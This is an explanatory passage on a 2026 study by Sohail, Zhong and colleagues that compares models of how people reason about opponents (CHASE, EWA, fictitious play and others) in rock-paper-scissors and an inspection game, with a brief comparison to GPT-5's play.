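Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared EWA with models of players who think about how their opponent thinks. They analysed rock-paper-scissors games in which 184 people each played 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents, believing they were playing other people. The simplest opponent did not reason about the other player. The second tried to outguess a player like that, and the third tried to outguess a player like the second.

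In the winning model, CHASE, a player keeps revising beliefs about how many steps ahead the opponent is reasoning. The player predicts what an opponent at each level would do, weights the predictions by these beliefs and chooses a good reply. CHASE described people better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play, EWA, self-tuning EWA and another model of recursive reasoning. After allowing for the number of parameters, Sohail and colleagues estimated the probability that CHASE was the most common type among these people as 1.00, rounded to two decimal places.

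That figure expresses confidence in the ranking, not how well CHASE predicts. The experiment also suited the model, because each opponent really did reason at a fixed level. Sohail and colleagues did not test sophisticated EWA, whose players also anticipate what others will do. People showed clear adaptation only to the simplest opponent, and earnings were not significantly higher for those whom CHASE classed as adapting more often.

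The second game is a better guide to how much reasoning about an opponent can add to a forecast. Over 150 rounds, 67 people playing an employee chose whether to work or shirk, and a computer playing the employer chose whether to inspect them. The best of four models assumed that people consider how their own choices will change the employer's expectations. It beat fictitious play, reinforcement learning and a no-learning model in which each person works with a fixed probability. But it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 0.54, only about 0.003 higher than the no-learning model did.

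GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the inspection game and more in rock-paper-scissors, where it adapted to all three opponents. It also had an advantage because its instructions listed the last ten rounds, which people had to remember.
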